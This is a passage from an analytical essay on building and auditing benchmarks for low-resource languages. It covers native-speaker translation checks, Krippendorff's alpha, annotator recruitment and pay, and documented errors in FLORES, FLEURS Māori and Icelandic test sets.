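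At least one native speaker checked every translation for meaning and natural phrasing, and confirmed that the intended answer was still the only correct one. These checkers changed an average of 25 characters per item. Machine translation saved little work in three Nigerian languages, where they changed far more: 274 characters per item in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo.

Native speakers also found questions that rewording could not fix. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. The organisers dropped it and five others from every language, leaving 103. The Ekpeye version omits two more because the language has no words for north, south, east and west. Urhobo has words for only three colours (red, white and black), so its translator adapted the English words "blue" and "yellow". The question that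 uses them remains, but it now partly tests whether a model recognises an English loanword.

### What the models scored

The October 2025 version contained only questions written by native speakers. The best model at the time scored 91.7% across all languages, 95.6% in Western Europe and 80.2% in Sub-Saharan Africa. After correcting for guessing, the model appears to have known about 91% of the answers in Western Europe and 60% in Sub-Saharan Africa, a gap about twice as wide as the gap in scores.

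Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. Chang and colleagues tested 146 models for the current version, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though newer models have since overtaken these three. The best score was still under 90% in 12 languages on the native-authored questions and in six on the translated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the translated questions correctly in English but only 32% of them in Ekpeye, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

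The table gives the best score by any model in five African languages on both kinds of question. The figures in brackets are corrected for guessing in the same way.

| Language | Translated questions | Native-authored questions |
|---|---|---|
| Idoma | 37% (16%) | 75% (50%) |
| Isoko | 60% (47%) | 96% (92%) |
| Urhobo | 66% (55%) | 89% (78%) |
| Lingala | 92% (89%) | 72% (44%) |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% (93%) | 76% (52%) |

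Chang and colleagues take the results for Lingala and Malagasy as a sign that models have learned these languages better than the cultures. That is plausible, but the three Nigerian languages show the opposite pattern, and it is hard to believe that models have learned Isoko culture better than the Isoko language. The native-authored questions in those three languages all came from one community of linguists and may simply have been easier. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varies a lot between languages in this part of the benchmark.

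Manipuri, a language of north-eastern India, has two native-authored question sets in different scripts. The best score was 91% on the Bengali-script questions, which came from the Indian exam textbooks. It was under 65% on the Meitei-script questions, which native speakers wrote from scratch. The script may explain some of the gap, since models have probably seen less text in Meitei script, but the source of the questions probably matters too.

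No one ran a full test of human performance. Some groups had a native speaker answer the questions without seeing the labels, and the organisers did the same for Mandarin. In the 12 varieties with such results, 15 people scored 95.1% on average, and none scored below about 91%. By that measure, the best model of 2025 was already at about the human level in Western European languages. The human average is only a rough benchmark, because none of the 12 varieties is from Sub-Saharan Africa and groups that took the trouble to run a human test probably wrote better questions than average.

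### Measuring agreement

Some of those human scores are agreement rates. Four Tamil speakers chose the same answer on 95% of the items in one set. Three annotators labelled the Algerian and Moroccan Arabic questions, and any two of them agreed more than 95% of the time on average. The organisers converted such rates into accuracy scores by treating one annotator's labels as correct.

Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree. It can be misleading because annotators sometimes agree by chance, and they do so very often when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each rejected a random 7.3% of the items, the share that native speakers changed in the second review. They would agree on about 86% of the items, nearly always by both accepting them, even if they shared no view of what makes a question bad.

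Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

With two annotators, observed disagreement is the share of items on which their labels differ. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the labels, regardless of item, are different. If a of the n labels are "yes" and b are "no", that probability is 2ab ÷ (n(n − 1)).

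Suppose two annotators judge whether each of ten questions is acceptable. In both cases below, they disagree on two questions, so raw agreement is 80% and observed disagreement is 0.20.

| How the two annotators label ten items | "Yes" labels | "No" labels | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes–yes, three no–no, two splits | 12 | 8 | 2 × 12 × 8 ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.505 | 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.505 = 0.60 |
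| Eight yes–yes, two splits | 18 | 2 | 2 × 18 × 2 ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.189 | 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.189 = −0.06 |

In the case with an alpha of 0.60, the annotators agree on which questions to reject three times out of five, which would be unlikely by luck. In the case with an alpha of −0.06, whenever one annotator says "no", the other says "yes", so they agree slightly less than chance would predict. These labels give no evidence that the two recognise bad questions in the same way, even though they gave the same label to eight items out of ten.

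Alpha is unstable when one label is this rare. If the two "no" labels had fallen on the same item, alpha would have been 1 instead of −0.06. A low alpha on a small set with few rejections might mean that the annotators are unreliable, or only that there were too few bad items to judge their reliability. Publishing the label counts alongside alpha helps.

Choosing the right answer is a more balanced task than accepting or rejecting items, because the organisers shuffled the answers so that each position is correct about half the time. Expected disagreement is then about 0.5, and 95% raw agreement gives an alpha of about 0.90. For accepting or rejecting items, with 7.3% rejected, 90% raw agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.26, so a given percentage of raw agreement is not equally good evidence in both tasks.

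Alpha also works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with graded scales, where it can count a three-point disagreement as worse than a one-point disagreement. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom it is named, suggested relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. These cutoffs are conventions. A high alpha does not prove that the labels are right, since two annotators from the same town may agree perfectly on a custom that people fifty miles away have never heard of.

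### When annotators disagree

A benchmark usually needs one correct answer per item, so its builders need a way to settle disagreements. The simplest is majority vote, which Singh and colleagues used to decide which MMLU questions were culturally sensitive. It is quick and gives no single person the final say. But it needs at least three annotators, who are hard to find in a language with few available speakers, and it always overrules the minority. If two of the three annotators are from the capital and the third speaks a different dialect, the third will be outvoted whenever the dialects call for different answers.

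Another method is adjudication, in which someone reviews the disagreements and settles them, sometimes after discussion with the annotators. For the Slovenian, Croatian, Serbian and Macedonian items, a second person with a good knowledge of the language answered the questions without seeing the labels, and the group then adjusted the labels that differed from those answers. This takes more time than a vote but is better at finding ambiguous or broken questions. However, the adjudicator's variety of the language can become the standard for everyone else.

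Builders can also keep several labels, by accepting more than one answer or publishing each annotator's choice. This preserves real differences between speakers but makes scoring harder, because a model's answer is no longer simply right or wrong when native speakers disagree. *Global PIQA* allows one correct answer per item, so its organisers mostly handled regional differences by splitting the language. For example, Mexican and Peninsular Spanish have separate items that differ in topics, vocabulary and grammar, and a native speaker living in each country checked that country's items. Splitting works for varieties with enough contributors, but the Swahili items mix Kenyan and Tanzanian contributions in one set.

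Writers and reviewers often disagree about spelling without either being wrong. Tunisian Arabic is mainly spoken and has no standard spelling, so two careful writers may spell the same word differently. Javanese has a written standard, but many people don't follow it, and the Javanese group let its annotators spell as they normally do. A reviewer who "corrects" such spellings makes the text more uniform but less like what people write. The Uyghur group ran a spell-checker over its items, which is reasonable for a language with an established standard but would remove many natural spellings in Javanese or Tunisian Arabic.

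Knowing where each annotator comes from helps distinguish dialect from error. Suppose four annotators, two from the north and two from the south, judge whether ten sentences sound natural. All four accept five sentences and reject two, and on the other three the northerners say yes and the southerners say no. Alpha for the whole group is 0.57, low enough for many researchers to call the labels unreliable. Within each region it is 1, so the low score comes from a difference in dialect, and the three disputed sentences are good northern speech.

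A careless annotator would disagree with people from the same region as often as with anyone else. Reviewers can make it easier to tell carelessness from dialect differences by answering whether each sentence is wrong and whether they would say it that way themselves. A southerner who answers "no" to both has found a dialect difference, and the builders can keep the sentence and record which variety it belongs to.

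## Who are the annotators, and how are they paid and credited?

*Global PIQA* gave its question writers co-authorship instead of pay. Other projects recruit volunteers from a language community, hire annotators through agencies, or pay workers through organisations such as Karya, an Indian non-profit. These arrangements attract different people, so the choice affects whose version of a language a benchmark tests and how many mistakes it contains.

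### Researchers who work for authorship

Chang and colleagues argue that offering contributors authorship yields better questions than paying them. Researchers who speak a language know what a test item should look like, and many of them build technology for that language, so a good benchmark is useful to them. On this view, paid outsiders have little incentive to write well. The organisers also consider authorship less exploitative than payment.

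Their own results only partly support this. The Malayalam contributors had the same incentives as everyone else and still submitted many nonsensical questions. Every group with an accepted dataset also earned the same credit, regardless of how much work it had done.

I think the bigger problem is that authorship attracts people whose careers benefit from a publication. The contributors to the first version came from 173 universities and companies, and ranged from undergraduates to professors. A palm-oil seller probably knows more about thinning palm oil than most doctoral students, but would gain very little from being an author.

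Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) let contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* choose between authorship and money. The benchmark extends the INCLUDE exam collection to 91 languages and more than 220,000 questions. People who took money for new exam questions earned $0.50 per question for 300 to 500 questions, rising to $0.70 per question for 1,201 to 2,000. They earned five cents more per question for text they had to extract by hand, and a bonus of 5% or 10% depending on how many subjects they covered. Someone delivering 2,000 questions on two subjects, with no extraction by hand, would earn $1,470. Beyond 2,000, the rate fell to $50 per extra thousand, or five cents a question.

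The low rate for very large collections keeps a few big languages from using up the budget. But the rate per question is lowest for small collections, and in a language that schools barely use, there may be only 300 questions to collect. Finding them probably takes more work per question than downloading thousands of Spanish ones.

### Volunteers

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes Aya, a project led by Cohere's research arm in which fluent speakers, working as volunteers, wrote and corrected 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages over about a year. Most of this material is for training models, though the project also released a set of prompts for testing them. Nearly 3,000 people in 119 countries registered. They earned points on a public leaderboard, two for writing a new example and up to three for rating and editing an existing one.

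The work was spread very unevenly. People registered for 134 languages, but fewer than half of those had enough contributions to be included. Many volunteers stopped after one or two examples, while one or two people dominated some languages. Singh, Vargus and colleagues warn that the French examples might cover the history and food of France and leave out Québec, Togo and Senegal. This would be a more serious fault in a benchmark than in training data, because models would be scored against one person's habits.

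The volunteers were also not typical speakers. About 68% were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. At first they could log in only through Discord, a chat service that few people use in some countries, so the team added Google login.

Marivate's two general criticisms of such projects are that volunteers get tired and drop out, which leaves some languages with little data, and that recruiting online tends to over-represent emigrants and people with good internet access. Aya's uneven contributions fit the first criticism, and its login problem fits part of the second. Its figures can't show how many volunteers had emigrated, because they give only where people lived, so a Tajik speaker in Berlin would count under Germany.

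Masakhane, a network of African researchers, involves native speakers at every stage of a project, including the decisions about what to build. In 2020 it published a translation dataset for 30 African languages, with the symbol ∀, meaning "for all", in the first author's place. Masakhane has since become a common place to look for contributors. *Global PIQA* and *INCLUDE-2.0* both used it, so several benchmarks may depend on many of the same people.

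A community can also start the work itself. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, that grew out of a WhatsApp discussion about Bible translation. Its 77 translators and four reviewers all come from the same WhatsApp group, and the reviewers are the group's administrators. The developers added voice recording so that elders less comfortable writing Hula could take part. The platform collects translations rather than test questions, but a benchmark could use the same structure, though its main weakness would be that four people set the standard for everyone.

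### The charge of extraction

Volunteering can become exploitation. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 people who work on languages with few or moderate resources. More than two-thirds said they had at least once gone without proper credit, for example because they weren't paid for a long annotation task or weren't named as authors after a substantial contribution. Some reported being offered company merchandise for months of work. Others had been told that helping speakers of the language should be reward enough.

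We can't tell from the survey how common this is, because the researchers recruited through social media, mailing lists and direct emails, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. They acknowledge the risk of selection bias. Most respondents worked in research, so we can learn little from the survey about villagers who label data on their phones. Working for authorship can go badly too. Some respondents said that more prominent researchers had taken first authorship of papers after contributing little or nothing.

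Marivate argues more broadly that researchers often treat a language as raw material, and that its speakers do intensive work without recognition, money or control over the resulting models. Pay and credit are easier to fix than control over the data, which raises separate legal questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend legally binding contracts for paid work and an agreement about authorship before a project starts. They would also let annotators earn authorship by, for example, analysing a model's errors in their language.

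### Agencies

Agencies suit researchers who need a known amount of work by a fixed date. For *Aksharantar* (2022), a dataset of words from Indian languages written in more than one script, researchers hired 68 native speakers through two agencies, choosing only candidates who made errors on fewer than 5% of the words in a pilot task. The pay was two rupees (2.6 US cents) per word. More experienced annotators then checked the results.

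Hiring annotators through an agency depends on the agency having suitable people. For *IndicVoices* (2024), a speech collection in 22 Indian languages, researchers easily found agencies for Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Commercial agencies often lacked a local presence for Dogri, Manipuri and Santali, whose speakers mostly live in remote areas. The project used agencies for ten languages and foundations, universities or social workers for the other twelve.

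### Karya

Karya, a non-profit that started in Bengaluru in 2021, tries to combine the scale of an agency with better terms for workers. It sells language data to technology companies, governments and researchers. Workers do short tasks on their phones, such as reading sentences aloud. In 2023, TIME reported that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times India's minimum wage, with a 50% bonus for recordings that passed a check. Workers also receive the proceeds when Karya resells data they made. By 2023, it had paid $116,000 in these royalties to about 4,000 people.

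Each worker's total earnings are small. The villagers TIME met had each earned just under $50 for about six hours of work. Karya's figures for July 2026 are $4.42 million in wages and more than 200,000 registered workers, an average of about $22 each, though some may not have done any tasks yet. Karya describes the work as a supplement to other income.

Karya's recruitment is its most useful practice for benchmark builders to copy. When Karya opened its app to anyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. It then began giving access codes to local charities, which chose people by income and background. Its average worker is now a woman in her early twenties who has finished or nearly finished secondary school.

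*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a health benchmark that Karya workers wrote in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Fifteen people wrote questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, for 10 rupees (about 12 cents) per question. Karya reviewed the questions and returned those that needed changes. One question was how someone who has had a Caesarean can prepare for a normal delivery, a kind of question that exam papers rarely contain.

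The annotators were still a narrow group, all aged 19 to 36 and regular chatbot users, and all but one had been to university. They also wrote the questions about caring for elderly relatives. Credit was uneven too. Five health charities supplied the topics and the criteria for good answers in unpaid interviews, while the paper's eight authors all work for the three organisations that ran the project.

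### What the published rates amount to

Most published rates are per item, which makes it hard to tell what people earned per hour. Rates also vary between projects. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation benchmark for Nigerian languages, paid translators $0.50 a sentence, more than $11,000 in total. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a Kenyan speech dataset, paid its translators $0.08 a sentence, though the sentences may differ in length and difficulty. At that rate, a translator would have to finish more than one sentence a minute to earn $5 an hour.

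| Project | Work | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | Collecting an exam question | $0.50–0.70 |
| *NaijaS2ST* | Translating a sentence | $0.50 |
| Hamna and colleagues | Writing a health question | Rs 10 (about $0.12) |
| *AfriVoices-KE* | Translating or writing a sentence | $0.08 |
| *Aksharantar* | Rewriting a word in another script | $0.026 |

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) reports both pay and time for the Karya workers who judged the answers of 30 models in ten Indian languages. They earned 10 rupees per judgement, and each took about five minutes, so the hourly rate was about 120 rupees, or roughly $1.45. The paper describes this as several times the minimum wage, which fits TIME's figures, but it is less than a third of the $5 hourly minimum that Karya advertised in 2023. The five-minute estimate may be too high, or judging may have paid less than recording. Rates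 were higher by 2026, when NDTV reported 450 rupees an hour for Karya's basic work and up to $25 an hour for the most technical tasks.

### Does pay attract careless work?

Someone paid by the item earns more by working faster, so Chang and colleagues' worry is reasonable, but builders can limit the problem. *Aksharantar* used a pilot task to remove inaccurate people at the start, and Karya pays a bonus for accuracy. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their comparisons with the two answers swapped, and the workers gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, much more often than if they had been clicking at random.

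Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research told TIME that recordings from Karya typically have an error rate under 1%. This is weaker evidence because Bali is an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board and because reading a sentence aloud is much easier than writing a test question.

Checks of this kind work best when someone already knows the right label. A builder can add a hundred items with known labels to a labelling task, but can't do the same when a worker is writing a question about a local festival. Another speaker has to read the question and judge whether it is true, clear and worth asking. So the case for offering authorship is stronger for writing questions than for labelling them. Nobody seems to have given the same writing task to paid workers and to would-be authors and counted the errors. Romanou and colleagues are in a good position to try something close, although their contributors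 chose their own group, which would make the comparison less reliable.

### What 5,500 annotations cost

Suppose a builder wants five native speakers to label each of 1,000 texts. Adding 10% control items, whose correct labels the builder already knows, makes 1,100 texts and 5,500 annotations. At Watts and colleagues' pace of five minutes per annotation, that takes 458 hours. Simpler labels might take only two minutes each, or 183 hours in total.

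*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) gives an upper range for annotators' pay, with annotators hired through an agency at $14 to $30 an hour, depending on the country and experience.

| Hourly wage | Five minutes each | Two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| $1.45 (implied by *PARIKSHA*) | $665 | $266 |
| $5 (Karya's 2023 minimum) | $2,292 | $917 |
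| $14 (agency, low end) | $6,417 | $2,567 |
| $30 (agency, high end) | $13,750 | $5,500 |

The controls take a tenth as much work as the real texts, and they are worth including because they help the builder identify annotators who guess. With two possible labels, an annotator who guesses will get about 50 of the 100 controls right and rarely more than 60, while a careful one should get 90 or more. With five annotators, the builder can discard one annotator's labels and still have four for every text.

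Besides wages, the builder has to pay for training, a pilot, someone to settle disagreements and, if it uses one, an agency's fee. Fieldwork adds to the cost. *AfriVoices-KE* paid coordinators for Maasai and Somali about $5 for each recruit who finished an hour of recordings, and hiring a venue cost $23 to $38 a day.

For a small language, finding enough annotators may be harder than finding the money to pay them. Five people would each need to work 92 hours, or more than two full working weeks. If each person handles 250 texts, as in the agency study, the builder needs 22 people. If each works six hours, as the villagers in Karya's project did, the builder needs 77, which is as many translators as the Hula platform has.

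### The annotation scarcity paradox

Marivate's "annotation scarcity paradox" is that researchers can now build and scale language models much faster than they can find people qualified to evaluate them. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a fluent reader can check whether a word is translated correctly, but judging whether a long answer is accurate, natural and culturally appropriate takes deeper knowledge and more time. If researchers keep publishing scores without qualified evaluators, reported progress may not reflect what models can do for speakers.

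The evidence that annotators are scarce comes from a history of the field since 2014, in which researchers often relied on very small annotation teams, and from the small number of languages that have benchmarks. Marivate also points out that GPT-4o averaged only 59% across the 64 African languages in AfroBench, which are among the better-resourced African languages. That score shows the weakness of an old model, not a shortage of annotators. The small number of languages with benchmarks doesn't establish a shortage either, since a language may have no benchmark because nobody qualified is available or because nobody has paid for one.

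Marivate acknowledges the argument's limits. It is a narrative review, so Marivate chose papers by theme instead of searching exhaustively. Most of the evidence is African, and Marivate is an active member of the community the review describes. Marivate expects similar patterns in Southeast Asia and the Americas and invites researchers there to test this.

Karya's experience is the best evidence against a general shortage of annotators. Its chief executive, Manu Chopra, told TIME that millions of people would take the work, and that the limit was the number of paying clients. Chopra has an interest in saying so, but the villagers TIME met had also done every task available to them and wanted more. Their work was reading aloud in Kannada, which has about 60 million speakers. But work on Irish compound nouns needed linguistic training, and the researchers could not find enough native speakers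 who had it.

The paradox is therefore most convincing for small languages and for expert judgements. For simpler tasks in large languages, the shortage looks more like one of money and organisation, as when *IndicVoices* found no suitable agency for Santali. More funding would quickly produce more Kannada labels but not more Irish-speaking linguists. Where speakers or experts are scarce, Marivate suggests using a statistical method called item response theory to focus their work on the items that best distinguish between models.

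### What builders should record

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a standard format for describing a dataset's speakers and annotators. Marivate asks researchers to build on it by reporting the size of the team, the annotators' backgrounds, their pay and the power relations in the project. Ousidhoum and colleagues would add the researchers' own connection to the language, including how well they speak it.

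Readers of a low-resource benchmark most need to know how many items each person wrote or labelled, which would show whether one or two people dominated a language, as happened in Aya. They also need each annotator's home region and language variety, to separate dialect from error, and both the pay and the time per item, to work out an hourly wage.

Marivate gives no figure for how often papers include all this. But *Who Annotates in NLP?* found that most papers on socially grounded topics don't even say whether their annotators were native speakers. Even careful projects leave out some details. Watts and colleagues followed Bender and Friedman's framework and published pay and time, but collected no information about their annotators beyond native language. Hamna and colleagues published their annotators' age, gender and education, but gave a price per task instead of an hourly wage.

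Full disclosure can also conflict with privacy. Millions of Hindi speakers fit the description "a woman in her twenties from Uttar Pradesh", but the same amount of detail could identify the one Ekpeye speaker who wrote all 100 native-authored questions in that language for *Global PIQA*. This does no harm to someone already named as an author, but a paid annotator may not want to be identified, so builders of small benchmarks should ask before they publish such details.

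## How many errors do published benchmarks contain?

*Global PIQA*'s reviewers caught its 22 nonsensical Malayalam questions before the benchmark was released. Many other benchmarks get their first careful review only after researchers have started using them. When native speakers have reviewed released benchmarks, they have wanted to change between about 6% and 100% of the items. That share depends on how the benchmark was built and how strict the reviewers were, so published error rates are hard to compare.

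### The FLORES quality rule

FLORES is a widely used test of machine translation. For its first large version, described in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021), professional translators translated 3,001 English sentences from Wikipedia's sister sites into 101 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) extended it to about 200. To score a translation system, a program compares the system's output with the human translation, called the reference, often by counting the words and word sequences they share. If the reference is wrong, a system that translates the sentence correctly loses points.

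For FLORES-101, one agency translated each language and another scored the result from 0 to 100. The reviewers recorded errors such as bad grammar, misspelling, omission, mistranslation and unnatural wording, and rated each one minor (the meaning is intact), major or critical (the sentence is unusable). A language needed a score of 90 to enter the benchmark, and the builders sent translations in 45 languages back to be redone at least once. The final reviewers read a 20% sample, or about 600 sentences per language.

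A score of 90 does not mean that 90% of the sentences are correct. Goyal and colleagues never published the exact formula, so Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, tried two plausible ones when they audited the benchmark. One is based on the number of words:

score = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) ÷ number of words

The English sentences average 21 words. If the translations are about as long, a set with one minor error in every sentence would score 95% and pass. The other formula gives each sentence three points if it is correct, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical one, then divides the total by the maximum. The same set would score 67% and fail. Readers who don't know which formula produced a score can't tell whether a passing set is nearly error-free or has a minor error in every sentence.

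The builders also forbade translators to use machine translation, but their automatic checks showed that copying from translation engines was the most significant problem in the first drafts. A copied reference favours systems that resemble the engine it came from. The check flagged a sentence if it was very similar to one engine's output and, where two engines covered the language, much less similar to the other's. The builders sent a set back only if the check flagged more than 10% of its sentences, so a set could pass with some copied sentences. A translator who reworded the machine's output enough would also escape the check.

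### Corrections in four African languages

For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues had volunteer native speakers compare the published translations with the English and correct them. The volunteers were university students and researchers in computing and linguistics. They worked on the two public parts of FLORES, the development split and the test split. Researchers use the first while building a system and the second to report its final score.

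| Language | Development sentences changed (of 997) | Test sentences changed (of 1,012) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |
| Xitsonga | No figure | 83 (8.2%) |
| isiZulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |

One Hausa sentence is about the American organisation Planned Parenthood. The translator rendered its name word for word, first as *Iyayen Tsararru*, from the Hausa for "parents" and "planned", and later in the same sentence as *Tsararren Iyaye*. A Hausa reader would be unlikely to recognise the organisation. The correctors restored the English name.

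They suspected that much of the Hausa was machine-translated. Few sentences exactly matched the output of Google Translate, but several wrong word choices did. Google Translate may have changed since the original work, so this evidence is only suggestive. They also found that several of its current translations were better than the FLORES ones, so a good system could lose points for disagreeing with a bad reference. Other corrections were smaller. For example, the translators had often typed plain "b" and "d" for the Hausa letters "ɓ" and "ɗ".

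Abdulmumin and colleagues do not explain why the two Hausa splits differ so much. The English sentences are unlikely to be the reason, because both splits draw on the same three sources, and in Northern Sotho and isiZulu the two splits needed similar numbers of corrections. Different translators may have worked on the two Hausa splits. Or the correctors may have applied different standards when they picked out the sentences that needed attention, which was their first step. A corrector who picked only the worst sentences would change few sentences but change those heavily.

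The size of the edits fits the second explanation better. Changed sentences needed about 19 edits per 100 words in the development split and about 40 in the test split, or 4.9 and 10.2 edits per sentence. A test split with a few terrible passages and otherwise good Hausa would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't settle the matter. Having one person reread a hundred random sentences from each split probably would. Until someone does that, 6.9% is best treated as a minimum.

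FLORES's own quality sample was large enough to reveal the errors in the Hausa development sentences. A random fifth of those sentences would have included about 126 of the 632 that the correctors later changed. Either the original reviewers accepted sentences that the correctors would not, or the scoring formula allowed the sentences to pass despite the errors.

Goyal and colleagues had named Zulu as a low-resource language that could score well on their quality measure, yet the correctors changed about a fifth of the Zulu sentences. Some of the errors were inconsistencies, such as writing January as "January", "uJanuwari" and "uMasingana" in different places. A person would understand all three, but a program that counts matching words would penalise a system for choosing a different one from the reference.

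Abdulmumin and colleagues published the corrected files but did not rescore any translation system on them, so we know how much the text changed but not whether the corrections would affect translation results.

### Other rereadings of FLORES

*Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports an earlier check, in which a native Yoruba-speaking linguist read a random 57% of the Yoruba set in FLORES-101. The linguist found misspellings, words spelled in several ways, loanwords that did not follow Yoruba spelling, and wrong tone marks, which can change a word's meaning. The paper lists the types of error but gives no error rate.

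Taguchi and colleagues did give error rates. For each of four languages, one native speaker judged the first 50 development sentences using the original error categories. All four speakers were fluent in English and had some translation experience.

| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Sentences with critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
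| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

Asante Twi passes the 90% rule on the word-based formula even though its reader found errors in nearly half the sentences. The other three languages fail on both formulas. In the English version of one Jinghpaw sentence, police ask protesters to move back on to the pavement because they need to balance the right to protest with the traffic building up. In the translation, they tell people to move aside and to organise the houses that were blocking the way.

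These rates are rough. FLORES takes its sentences in short runs from the same article, so the first 50 probably come from about 15 articles and may not be typical. Each language had only one reader, so there is no measure of agreement between readers. The South Azerbaijani reader marked 29 sentences as misspelled and reported one consistent fault, the absence of an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. Spelling varies in modern South Azerbaijani, so part of the error rate may reflect the reader's preference. The Japanese results are also inconsistent, because the audit records untranslated text 25 times but the reader judged only 16 sentences to be incorrect.

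These problems are far from enough to explain how bad the Jinghpaw result is. But the choice of English sentences is partly to blame, because the reader knew of no accepted Jinghpaw term for "pit stop" and the language has no native word for the season of spring.

Audits don't always reach the people who use the data. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic measures of translation quality, is built on FLORES and still describes the FLORES translations as "carefully validated by multiple native speakers". That may be true of many of the 200 languages, since auditors have reread the translations in only a few, but it isn't true of all of them.

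### Māori text and speech

Errors in FLORES can also spread to benchmarks built from it. FLEURS, a speech recognition benchmark, consists of recordings of people reading FLORES sentences aloud. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), Duncan, Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, assessed the Māori text and recordings as they would assess a student of the language.

They found grammatical mistakes typical of beginner and intermediate learners, such as misuse of the small words *i*, *ki* and *mō*. Many came from following English sentence structure. The translator had described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy, although Māori has other words for congestion. Macrons, the lines over vowels that mark them as long, were often wrong, as in "Ēngari" for *engari*.

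The recordings added more errors. There appeared to be only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation. Some also misread their lines. In one recording, the speaker says *haehae* where the written sentence has *hiahia*. A speech recogniser that correctly wrote down what the speaker said would lose points, because the scoring program compares its output with the written sentence.

Duncan and colleagues give examples but no error rate, so we can't tell whether the Māori data has more errors than the Hausa or isiZulu data. They were also presenting a rival benchmark they had built from the station's recordings. Still, any Māori speaker can easily check the specific mistakes they cite.

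As Te Hiku Media improved its speech recogniser on recordings of native-speaking elders, the recogniser's scores on FLEURS got progressively worse. Duncan and colleagues suggest that FLEURS contains too little native-sounding speech. Errors in FLEURS may also contribute, as may the difference between conversation and encyclopedic sentences read aloud. Whatever the cause, a developer relying on FLEURS would have concluded that the newer models were worse.

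### Twelve Icelandic benchmarks

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked twelve test sets for Icelandic. They drew random samples of 250 items from the largest sets and about a tenth of each of the others, 1,736 items in all. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, gave every item one of three labels:

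- valid;
- flawed, for errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary;
- severely flawed, for wrong answers and for items that were clearly or poorly machine-translated.

The table shows six of the twelve sets. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text, and ARC consists of American grade-school science questions. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Set | How its builders made it | Items sampled | Result | Alpha |
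|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | None valid | 0.22 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | Under 10% valid | 0.31 |
| ARC, EuroEval version | Machine translation | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed | 0.39 |
| ARC, Miðeind version | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed | 0.61 |
| MultiWikiQA | Questions written by a language model from Wikipedia | 250 | Under half valid | 0.71 |
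| WinoGrande | Human translation and localisation | 109 | None severely flawed | 0.54 |

EuroEval and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, run the two public leaderboards for Icelandic. Each has a version of ARC translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Miðeind's is better, so the way a builder uses a translation model can matter a great deal. EuroEval's version includes a question that consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Miðeind's version still has errors. Replacing foreign names with Icelandic ones turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about how his process for treating milk helps people.

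Human checking made a clear difference when a language model wrote the questions. IcelandicQA and MultiWikiQA both contain model-written questions based on Wikipedia. People checked and corrected IcelandicQA, and the raters found it much better than MultiWikiQA, though it still had some errors. One MultiWikiQA question asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The accompanying article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and doesn't mention a Sigurjón. The listed answer is Salvör's parents.

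Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties, did worse than the raters expected. Its makers say that fluent experts wrote every translation without machine translation. But in the Icelandic version of one question, whose possible answers are all countries or other political entities, the correct answer, Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country. No fluent translator would make that mistake, so at least some of the translators probably used machine translation. FLORES's builders also had trouble with translators copying machine output, and a ban on machine translation is evidently hard to enforce through an agency.

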